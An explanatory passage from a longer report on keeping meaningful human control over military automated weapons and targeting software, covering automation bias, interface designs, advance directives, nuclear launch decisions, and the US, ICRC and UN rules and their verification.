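The row for the "F-14" tag may be the most useful, because an officer could see that the tag only repeated a colleague's conclusion.

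The crew could still have explained the rest away. Iranian military aircraft had used civilian codes before, and the Aegis personnel whom Liebhaber and Feher studied were good at accommodating cues that didn't fit. Showing the age of each item might have warned the crew of USS Gettysburg that some IFF data was outdated, if the faulty equipment recorded the times correctly. But people can ignore such a warning, as officials reportedly did before the Minab strike.

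A list of evidence does not reduce emotional distance. Puscas suggests that immersive interfaces, which place the operator inside a three-dimensional simulation of the scene, might reduce the moral distance that worries Cummings. This could work for a drone with a camera. A warship's radar does not show people, so a designer would have to invent them, and drawing passengers around a track that might be a missile would be as misleading as leaving them out.

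### Explanations and misplaced trust

Artificial intelligence makes it harder to list the evidence for a label, because software may reach it by steps nobody can follow. Engineers have responded with "explainable AI", which gives reasons for an output in terms a person can understand. Puscas distinguishes this from display transparency, which shows what a system is doing as it operates and is probably more useful in combat.

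Transparency can help. Studies that Puscas reviews found that people performed better when a system showed how uncertain it was, including when they had to take over from it. Explanations have a more mixed record. They can reinforce a user's wrong idea of how the system works, overwhelm the user with detail, or persuade the user to accept an answer that needed checking. Reading them is also extra work in a fast engagement.

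Even a simple percentage can mislead. Puscas asks what an operator should do with an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target, and what the other 13% means. The answer depends on what else is in the sky. Suppose software correctly labels 87% of missiles and 87% of aircraft. If half of all tracks are missiles, a "missile" label is right 87% of the time. If only 5% are missiles, it is right in

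(0.05 × 0.87) / (0.05 × 0.87 + 0.95 × 0.13) ≈ 26%

of cases. A console that displays "87%" in both situations is badly wrong in one of them, and an officer who trusts it more because it shows a number is worse off than one who saw only the label.

An enemy can also exploit the software's confidence score. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a sensor that identifies a truck with 95% confidence when the "truck" is cardboard cut-outs of wheels, made to fool it. The score measures how well the image matches what the software learned, which may have little to do with what is on the road.

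Evidence against a label is probably the safest kind of explanation, because it gives the officer a reason to disagree. The Navy's experiment cannot confirm this, because the teams used all the prototype's modules together. Puscas warns that a fully explained system could leave the operator with all the blame for a mistake. That would be unfair to an operator who had only ten seconds to read the explanation.

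### Time to wait or ask

The obvious remedy for a yes-or-no prompt is a third button that keeps the target on the screen while the officer calls another unit. The button should show how long the officer can wait before losing the chance to fire. Otherwise, an officer who is afraid of waiting too long may treat the button as a "no".

Whether waiting is wise depends on what it might reveal and what it might cost. As before, *p* is the chance that the track really is a missile, and *M* and *F* are the harms of leaving a missile unengaged and of hitting a friendly aircraft. Let *r* be the chance that a check would expose a false label in time, and *d* the chance that the delay would let a real missile through. If the check never mistakes a missile for an aircraft, waiting does less harm than firing at once when

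(1 − *p*) × *r* × *F* > *p* × *d* × *M*.

If the label is right 90% of the time and a check would expose half the errors, the value of waiting depends on how many real missiles the delay lets through. If it lets through 2%, waiting is better unless an unengaged missile is more than about 2.8 times as bad as a downed friendly aircraft. If it lets through half, waiting is better only if the downed aircraft is more than nine times as bad as the missile. A wait button is therefore much more valuable against a distant, slow track than against a ballistic missile, and most valuable when the crew has someone to ask. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, so its *r* was low regardless of which buttons it had.

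Puscas describes another proposal, co-adaptive guidance, in which the interface adjusts to the operator's feedback and prompts them when the software lacks the information to decide. This would be a real improvement on a system that must classify everything it detects as "missile" or "aircraft". It fails if the software misclassifies something with high confidence, as it did with the Tornado.

Defaults that differ by threat are already in use. A captain can set them on Aegis. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Goalkeeper, a gun that defends ships against missiles. Crews use its automatic mode only against fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

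More settings also give crews more to remember. Research on automated cars, which Puscas reviews, found a dangerous range between partial and high automation, where drivers crashed because they overestimated what the car was doing. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 may have made the opposite mistake and underestimated what the batteries would do by themselves. A console with six defaults needs to show beside each track which default applies to it.

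### Judging before seeing the answer

A machine's advice can influence people before they have looked at anything else. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, cite a flight simulator study by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with an automated aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to announce, while people without the aid noticed 97% of them. In an earlier NASA simulation, an automated checklist recommended shutting down an engine although the ordinary instruments showed worse damage to the other one. Three-quarters of the crews with that checklist shut down the engine it named, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. Recordings showed that the crews with the automated checklist also discussed less information before deciding.

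A judge-first prompt is meant to prevent this by hiding the machine's answer until the user has entered their own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar designs on 199 people who were changing the ingredients of meals with an AI's help. One of the other designs made people wait for the advice, and the other made them ask for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and the designs mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking.

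Professionals reacted similarly. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a finding first did not slow them down, which surprised the researchers.

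This evidence suggests that asking people to judge first makes them more independent, which helps only if their own judgement is good. A crew that had committed to the answer "F-14" before seeing the civilian code might have defended it more stubbornly.

Committing to an answer isn't enough to prevent deference either. The participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments always identified the target before the robot gave its opinion, yet they usually changed their answer when it disagreed. They might have deferred even more if the robot had spoken first, but nobody tested this. The prompt probably works best when users can re-examine the evidence after a disagreement, which the radiologists could do but the drone participants could not.

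Such prompts would suit target lists better than missile defence. In the earlier example of 20 reviewers and 1,000 targets a day, an extra two minutes for a first judgement would leave 12.4 of the 14.4 minutes per target for everything else, which is workable when the target is a fixed building. A missile that arrives in 90 seconds doesn't leave time for this, but crews could practise judging first in training.

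French and Lindsay describe a precedent for this kind of practice. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation from its requirements and later restored it, partly so officers could navigate without GPS and partly so they could tell when it was wrong. Crews who regularly identify aircraft by hand would keep a similar ability to check an identification doctrine.

### A machine that offers several options

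French and Lindsay accept that AI can process more information than a stressed officer, but want it to generate options and leave the choice to people. The AI would propose several courses of action, explain the advantages and drawbacks of each, and point out assumptions. It should never offer only one option, because a single option sounds like an order.

They also imagine the software giving calm reminders, for example that civilians are likely to be present, that the rules forbid firing unless fired upon, and that it has detected no incoming rounds. They have in mind cases like the killings at Haditha, where, according to research they cite, the Marines failed to notice that a car was riding too high to be carrying a heavy load of explosives.

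French and Lindsay support the idea of a second voice with Milgram's finding that people disobeyed more readily when someone else questioned the experimenter. In one version of the experiment, two actors posing as volunteers refused to go on, and 36 of the 40 real volunteers then stopped before the maximum shock. But those volunteers saw people like themselves refuse at some apparent risk. A text message on a console may influence crews far less, or they may learn to dismiss it like any other routine warning.

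Their main historical example is also wrong, because they blame Aegis for identifying Flight 655 as an F-14, when the crew made that mistake. An option generator might still have helped the captain correct the crew's error by listing "hold fire and check the altitude" as a choice.

The proposal could fail even if the software always lists several options. The software could list one sensible plan beside two absurd ones, which would make the choice a formality, or it could omit the best plan. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) warns of a more general danger, "algorithmic monoculture". If every headquarters uses the same model, people lose the differences in thinking that would help them notice what the model misses. Even five options may all overlook the same thing if they come from one model.

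A headquarters could reduce these risks by combining the option generator with a judge-first prompt, so that staff write their own plan before they see the machine's list. French and Lindsay report no test of their idea. Cadets in Tossell and colleagues' study already had five options in front of them, but about half still changed their choice when an adviser recommended one. An option generator that also ranks its options may be hard to distinguish from a recommender.

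### Rehearsing control with soldiers

Automatic functions need a different remedy, because they may act when no one is making a decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO propose a method for designing teams of people and machines in which people make every moral decision, which they define as one that affects human values such as safety or privacy. A torpedo may carry out such a decision once a person has made it.

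The designers begin by writing scenarios with soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians, including scenarios in which things go wrong. They look for moments when values conflict, and choose a pattern for dividing the work at each one. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate several patterns with a surveillance drone that may have to fly low over civilians:

| Pattern | What happens | How it could fail |
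|---|---|---|
| Person takes over | The operator notices civilians and decides how high the drone should fly | The operator isn't watching closely |
| Machine alerts, person decides | The drone detects civilians and asks the operator | The drone doesn't recognise them |
| Person decides beforehand | The operator forbids low flight over civilians before take-off | The situation is one that nobody foresaw |
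| Person decides beforehand and again at the time | The operator sets a rule, then reviews it when the case arises | The radio link fails, or there is no time |

People who exercise control in advance can deliberate at length but know little about the actual case, while those who exercise it at the time know more but have less time to deliberate. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping a way to adjust them later. The patterns that rely on a person to take over are the most fragile. Puscas reports that people cannot stay alert for long when they only supervise. Asking them to search for particular objects or investigate anomalies can help, and giving them a meaningful task of their own works better than reminding them to pay attention.

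The last stage is testing. Testers ask whether people felt in control and whether they had the expertise, time and information to decide well. Afterwards, they also ask whether people thought the team's decisions were ethically right. The question about expertise, time and information is the most valuable, because Faas and colleagues' delivery drone study shows that people can feel responsible after choosing between useless buttons.

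Van Diggelen and colleagues tried part of the method for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion, working with dog-shaped robots to find victims and collect intelligence. The soldiers wanted control but did not want to approve everything the robots did. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight, and found it hard to tell whether a robot in front of them was friendly. In a workshop a week later, they pointed out that a robot with its camera 70 centimetres off the ground could miss people whom a standing soldier would see.

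These discoveries are useful to make before anyone builds the system, and the designers turned them into new requirements. But the trial used unarmed robots and only eight soldiers, and no group used a different design for comparison. The trial shows that the method can find faults with few resources. It is still unknown whether a team designed this way makes better moral decisions than an ordinary one.

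### Directives written before the mission

Devitt applies the idea of deciding beforehand to systems that act too fast, or too slowly, for anyone to supervise. The model is the advance care directive, which a patient signs to state which treatments to give or withhold if the patient later becomes unable to decide. A commander would similarly sign an *advance control directive* for a machine that will be out of reach.

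The signature comes at the end of a long process. The commander works with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and others, and rehearses the mission in a simulator that can slow it down or speed it up. A cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds runs slowly enough for people to discuss each step, while an underwater vehicle's months-long patrol passes in hours. The directive then records what the machine is, where and for which missions the commander allows its use, what risks the commander accepts, and who is responsible for each function. It also requires the machine to keep records for later review.

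This differs from switching on an Aegis doctrine because the commander must understand the cases the rule will cover and record that understanding. For the Patriot, a good planning team would have asked which friendly aircraft could match the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the answer was available because testers had already found that problem. Devitt also holds that a commander who received misleading or partial information has not validly agreed to the directive, just as a misinformed patient has not validly consented.

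Devitt acknowledges the weakness of the medical model. Considerable evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to produce the outcomes that matter to patients, because illness develops in ways that nobody discussed. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be limited to a few functions and will not change its mind. The limits do help, but the inability to change its mind is also the danger, because the machine will carry on where a doctor could see that the directive doesn't fit the case and hesitate.

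The directive is therefore most convincing for narrow tasks with few surprises. Devitt's own examples include robots that search mine tunnels and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. For an air-defence system near an airport, the directive would also need an expiry time and conditions under which the machine stops and waits. Devitt offers the directive as a philosophical proposal and reports no trial. A trial could give officers a mission that departs from the rehearsed one and measure how often they had foreseen the departure.

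### Intent built into the software

Annett and Giordano argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that a commander's final yes or no comes too late, because by then software has already positioned forces and ranked the targets. They think the commander's intent should shape all those earlier steps. Their proposal, SYNTHComm, would translate that intent into constraints and numerical weights built into the software.

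They borrow the mathematics of signal processing. An audio engineer can split sound into low and high frequencies and turn each up or down. Annett and Giordano likewise divide a machine's behaviour, *A*(*f*), into slow components, such as the mission's objectives, and fast ones, such as reactions to a new threat. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), sets how strongly each is expressed. If it works like an ordinary filter, the resulting behaviour is

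*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*).

A commander who wanted caution could leave the slow components at full strength and multiply the fast ones by 0.2.

The analogy fails for the decision to fire, because a weapon cannot fire one-fifth of a missile the way an engineer can make a note one-fifth as loud. Someone would still have to decide how a weight of 0.2 affects the choice between firing and holding fire. That rule would contain the moral judgement, and Annett and Giordano do not supply one. They also define *S*(*f*) as the machine's actual behaviour in their text but as "supervisory constraints" in a figure caption. They are working on fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of control between human and machine, but a system that uses it must still either fire or not.

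The proposal has also shifted. In April 2026, Annett and Giordano included compulsory human checkpoints and warned that when machines act within pre-set constraints, human influence falls "at the moment it matters most". In May they described pre-set constraints as the way to preserve human control. A system could have both checkpoints and constraints, but the May version would move authority away from decisions made at the time. In October they restated the idea for the Army in *The Evolution of the Loop* (Chauhan, 2026), which describes commanders as orchestrating people and machines together. None of the three articles reports a test.

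The weights could influence far more of what a system does than Devitt's directive could, and they could adapt as conditions change. But a commander can read a directive and object to a line in it, while few could tell from a weighting function that it would let a machine fire at an aircraft coming in to land. SYNTHComm would need a way to turn the weights back into examples that an officer could judge, which would bring it close to Devitt's rehearsals.

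### Hew's Moral View

All these designs depend on someone remembering why a feature is there. Hew proposes a running record, the *Moral View*, that tracks how choices in a system's design and intended use could affect moral agency. Hew modelled it on the Human Views that ergonomists use to record what a design will demand of its users.

An entry for the Vincennes might have noted that operators had to move the IFF control unit's distance setting by hand. It would also have named the person responsible for fixing this and listed the check that crews should make until it was fixed. Another entry could have covered the reuse of track numbers.

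The record could also help divide responsibility after an accident. Hew tentatively suggests that each person's share might depend on which parts of a system they could inspect or change, and how often they could intervene. A programmer who had two years to correct a fault would then normally bear more responsibility for it than an officer who had one minute to notice it.

Hew admits that listing a hazard does not show how to remove it. A Moral View could still be worth keeping, just as a ship's defect log is useful before anyone has repaired the defects. The greater risk is that nobody acts on it. Nobody acted on what testers had learned about the Patriot. Recording the hazard would have saved the Tornado's crew only if someone had the authority to keep the system out of use, or restrict its automatic mode, until the hazard was dealt with.

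## Should the features be banned, or only their use controlled?

Three kinds of rule can address a dangerous feature. A *ban* keeps the feature out of the system. A *requirement* means the system must include a particular feature, such as a clock showing the age of each piece of identification data. A *limit on use* allows the feature but restricts when commanders may switch it on, for example only during a missile attack and away from airline routes.

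The argument for a ban is that it works under pressure, whoever is using the system. An officer can lift a limit on use in seconds, and is most likely to do so when frightened or short of time. In April 2003, Patriot units relied on such a limit by keeping their launchers on standby, but one misunderstood order removed it. If the Patriot had been unable to fire without a person's approval, that order alone could not have caused a launch.

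The argument for limiting use is that a feature can be safe in one setting and deadly in another. A ban on firing by default would remove it near the airport, but also in a city where it may be the only protection against a saturation attack. Required features avoid this problem because they take no tool away, but crews can ignore them, as officials reportedly ignored the alerts about old data before the strike on the school at Minab.

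The choice between a ban and a limit depends largely on how often the limit fails. Let *s* be the share of nights on which a feature ought to be on, and *v* the share of the other nights on which someone leaves it on anyway. Let *B* be the good it does on a right night and *H* the harm it does on a wrong one. A limit on use is better than a ban if

*s* × *B* > (1 − *s*) × *v* × *H*.

If the feature should be on for 10% of nights, and crews wrongly leave it on for 5% of the other nights, limiting its use is better than banning it unless a night of wrong use does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a night of right use does good. If crews make that mistake on only 0.5% of the other nights, the threshold rises to about 22 times.

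Some features benefit nobody, such as reusing a track number without announcing it or showing an old IFF reply as if it were current. The only drawback of banning them would be the engineering work. The case for bans is therefore strongest for certain display faults, although diplomats and campaigners have argued mostly about automatic fire.

### Nuclear launch

Bans are hardest to argue against when the potential harm is enormous. For example, a machine that launched nuclear missiles by itself after detecting an attack might deter enemies, because it would guarantee retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead, but it could also start a nuclear war by mistake.

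The Soviet Union came close to such a mistake on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that monitored the country's new early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

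Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war. But he had a second source of evidence, some knowledge of the warning system's weaknesses, and the option of reporting that the warning was false. A launch system that relied only on the same satellites would have had none of these.

A limit on use would not have solved the problem. A rule allowing automatic launch only when the country is under attack would have depended on knowing whether it was, and the satellites got that wrong. A captain can usually tell open sea from an airline route without the sensor that labels the tracks, but a nuclear commander may have no such independent way to tell when the feature is safe to use.

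Defenders of limited automation can point to Perimeter, a nuclear command system that the Soviet Union put into service in the mid-1980s. By most accounts, leaders would activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The false alarm of 1983 would not have met these conditions, because there were no explosions. Soviet engineers later argued that Perimeter made war less likely, since leaders who knew that retaliation was assured could wait before launching. This is a serious argument for a system that passes the decision to surviving people, but it doesn't show any need to remove them. Missile submarines at sea also give leaders much the same assurance.

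*Launch on warning*, the policy of firing land-based missiles before an enemy's attack can destroy them, creates a forced choice even without automatic launch. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and detection, assessment and briefing could leave a president with less than ten minutes to decide. Waiting for confirmation may mean losing the missiles. This deadline comes from the speed of the attack and the vulnerability of the silos, so changing what appears on a screen cannot remove it. A government could remove it by planning to retaliate only after an attack has landed, which is a limit on use. For nuclear weapons, there is therefore good reason both to ban automatic launch and to limit launching because of a warning alone.

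Several nuclear powers have promised some form of human control:

| Who and when | What they promised | Force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Policy that a later government can replace |
| United States, Britain and France, paper for a nuclear treaty conference, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" in the same kinds of action | Political commitment |
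| United States and China, leaders' meeting, 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| US Congress, defence act for 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions" | Statement of policy in a law |

Russia had made no comparable public promise when China made its own. None of these promises is a treaty or provides for inspection. The 2022 promises are worded more broadly than the Chinese-American statement because they cover "informing" a decision, which includes the work of people who assess a warning, as Petrov did. A president could keep a promise about the decision alone while simply believing what a machine reported.

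### The American directive

The main American rule on conventional weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is partly about design. Builders must make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Trained operators must be able to understand the interface easily, see the system's status, and find clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

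The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires certain features, but it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to a comment Breaking Defense quoted when the 2023 version came out. That version grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a working group and a flowchart for officials, but no major new limits.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, so officials can accept automatic fire against missiles and demand more of a person's attention elsewhere, as supporters of limits on use would want. But it gives testers no number of seconds or list of options to check. Senior officials must approve the development and then the fielding of some autonomous weapons. The directive exempts from this approval human-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden or saturation attacks, provided they do not select people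 as targets. A warship's automatic fire against missiles therefore does not need approval, although the rules about interfaces still apply.

The directive may not keep this wording. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision and gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the aims were to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and called for tighter definitions. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

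The order shows how weak a policy can be as a safeguard. The strongest argument for a ban is that it remains in force under pressure, but an administration that wants weapons quickly can rewrite its own directive in three months. A ban set by law is harder to change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a first step by Congress, though the panel's approval alone does not make the rules law.

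### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty with firmer limits on autonomous weapons. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on developing or using those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This would ban a design feature, a target description that a person can match. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects that police forces and criminals could acquire these weapons.

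The ICRC's other main addition is a limit on use that would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus, which would be excluded because it might carry troops for a while and then return to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status this way.

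Both proposals would prevent some deaths that better displays would not. But neither would have saved the Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which is military by nature. A rule about which targets are lawful still depends on correct identification, so the ICRC also wants states to keep requirements that weapons identify targets predictably and reliably.

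### What the UN draft says about design

Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, combines all three kinds of rule:

- **Bans.** States may not use an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.
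- **Required features.** States should make sure that they can deactivate a weapon in time or that it can disable itself, and that it cannot significantly change its own mission without a person. They should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces".
- **Limits on use.** States should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

The draft also calls for states to "prevent and mitigate" automation bias "as much as possible", but this single line names no method. A state could comply by redesigning a display, adding an hour to a course or printing a warning in a manual, so the line doesn't settle whether design or training is to blame. The clause on interfaces is more useful to an engineer. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed the paragraph containing that clause, because users need a working understanding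 of a weapon to control it.

Another clause of the December draft would have required states to take its rules into account in the "design, development, and use" of these weapons. Human Rights Watch reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text adopted in early September does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It says that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. Its list of deletions does not include the clauses on interfaces and automation bias, so they may have survived.

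One late change to the text could help designers. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that it was difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon, so the text would instead require that it "can be understood", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The earlier wording was mainly about training, but the new wording also covers how engineers build the weapon.

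States already disagree about how much the adopted words require. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Russia's view that each state should choose its own "forms and methods" of human control. Türkiye told the United Nations meeting that references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control. If Russia's view prevails, a state could count a ten-second veto window as human control, and no other state could cite a rule against it.

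### The November decision

On 21 November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to start drafting international rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts have two years, 2027 and 2028, to write a text, and that states won't decide whether to make it legally binding until the drafting is done.

By September, 70 of the CCW's 128 members had called for treaty negotiations, Human Rights Watch reported. The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

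For designers, what an international agreement says may matter almost as much as whether it is binding. A binding treaty that only repeated the existing law of war would not change how consoles are designed, while a voluntary agreement with a precise interface standard could at least give armies requirements to write into contracts. But a state in a hurry could ignore a voluntary standard, and the states most reluctant to accept a binding treaty include two of the largest military powers.

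### Systems in which a person formally decides

The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Setting the target's parameters beforehand does not count as intervening. Applied to systems already described, the test gives these results:

| System | Does the description cover it? |
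|---|---|
| Aegis with Auto-Special on | Yes. It can fire at whatever meets the parameters |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Yes |
| Patriot in semi-automatic mode | Doubtful. A person approves each shot, but the same equipment can fire without one |
| Maven and other software that proposes targets | No. It does not fire anything |

Rules built on this description would not cover many of the features that worry critics. No treaty clause about autonomous weapons would limit how many targets a program may propose in an hour, or require a yes-or-no prompt to also offer "wait". The draft's line on automation bias would also protect only the people who activate and supervise autonomous weapons. It would not protect an officer who approves a program's targets one by one, even though that officer is the person most likely to be following a machine's advice.

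The boundary could even encourage bad design, because a manufacturer might take a weapon outside the rules by adding an "approve" button, even if the operator had no time to think before pressing it. Still, there is a good argument for a narrow definition. States have failed for more than a decade to agree on a treaty about weapons that fire without a person, and they would probably take longer to agree on one that covered every program that sorts intelligence for an army. A treaty could reduce the incentive for bad design without covering all such software if it counted approval as human intervention only when the operator had the time and means to check the target.

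Directive 3000.09 covers semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators select the targets, so its standard for interfaces applies to some systems that the UN description omits. The directive does not cover a separate program that only supplies a list of targets, but a voluntary declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 does. The declaration asks states to train users to understand a system's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias, so it relies more on training than on design.

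The ICRC is less strict about decision support, which it accepts as long as people make the legal judgements themselves. That condition implies that systems must have some features, since nobody can judge proportionality from a screen that leaves out civilians, but it does not ban any. Until states agree on more, the main legal check on an officer who approves targets too quickly is the existing duty to take precautions, which applies to what the officer and the commanders do, however the software is designed.

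### Checking what is in the software

Missiles are physical objects that arms inspectors can count, but a banned default may be a single line in a settings file, which a crew could change after the inspectors left. How well inspectors could verify a ban would therefore depend on the feature.

A display is the easiest feature to check because it has no effect unless the operator can see it. An inspector could play a crew a recorded scenario in which an aircraft climbs while its IFF data grows old, and check whether the screen shows both the climb and the age of the data. The army could install a special version for the inspection, but its crews would then have to fight with a different display from the one they trained on.

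An inspector could test a default by feeding the system simulated tracks while the operator does nothing. If the system ordered a launch in even 1% of such cases, 300 tests would almost certainly reveal it, because the chance of seeing no launch at all would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The result would apply only to the settings and kinds of track tested. A hidden wartime mode that needed a code would never appear.

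An inspector who read the program could find a hidden mode. The inspector could then compute a *hash*, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash of the software on other ships. But militaries guard this code, because an enemy who read it might learn how to fool the weapon. Reading the code would also reveal little about a component that uses machine learning, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that no inspector can interpret.

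Hardware offers a stronger guarantee than software. If the firing circuit has a physical gap that only a hand-turned key can close, an inspector can trace the wires, and no software update can close the gap. Crews of land-based nuclear missiles have long used keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both. A treaty that required such a key could rule out launch by default. It could not ensure that the person turning the key had thought about the target, and the captain of the USS Vincennes turned a firing key before his ship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

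Foreign inspectors are unlikely to get the access that most of these checks need, but the army buying the system can demand it. The research institute SIPRI points out, in a note for a meeting listed by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, that armies set their requirements for human-machine interaction during procurement. A buyer can refuse to pay for a console that silently reuses track numbers, and can repeat the tests after every update. A ban on a feature is therefore more practical as a purchasing rule than as a treaty. Because such a rule relies on testing, shorter testing, one of Gallego's concerns, would directly threaten it.

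Purchasing rules do not restrain an army that wants the feature, so records of each engagement may be the best available check. The December draft relies on states to investigate their own incidents and does not mention outside inspectors. A future text could require each system to record what the operator saw, which default applied and how long the operator had to decide, and require states to share that record after a civilian aircraft is shot down. Recordings of this kind were available to the inquiry into the Vincennes but not to outsiders trying to explain the loss of Flight 752.
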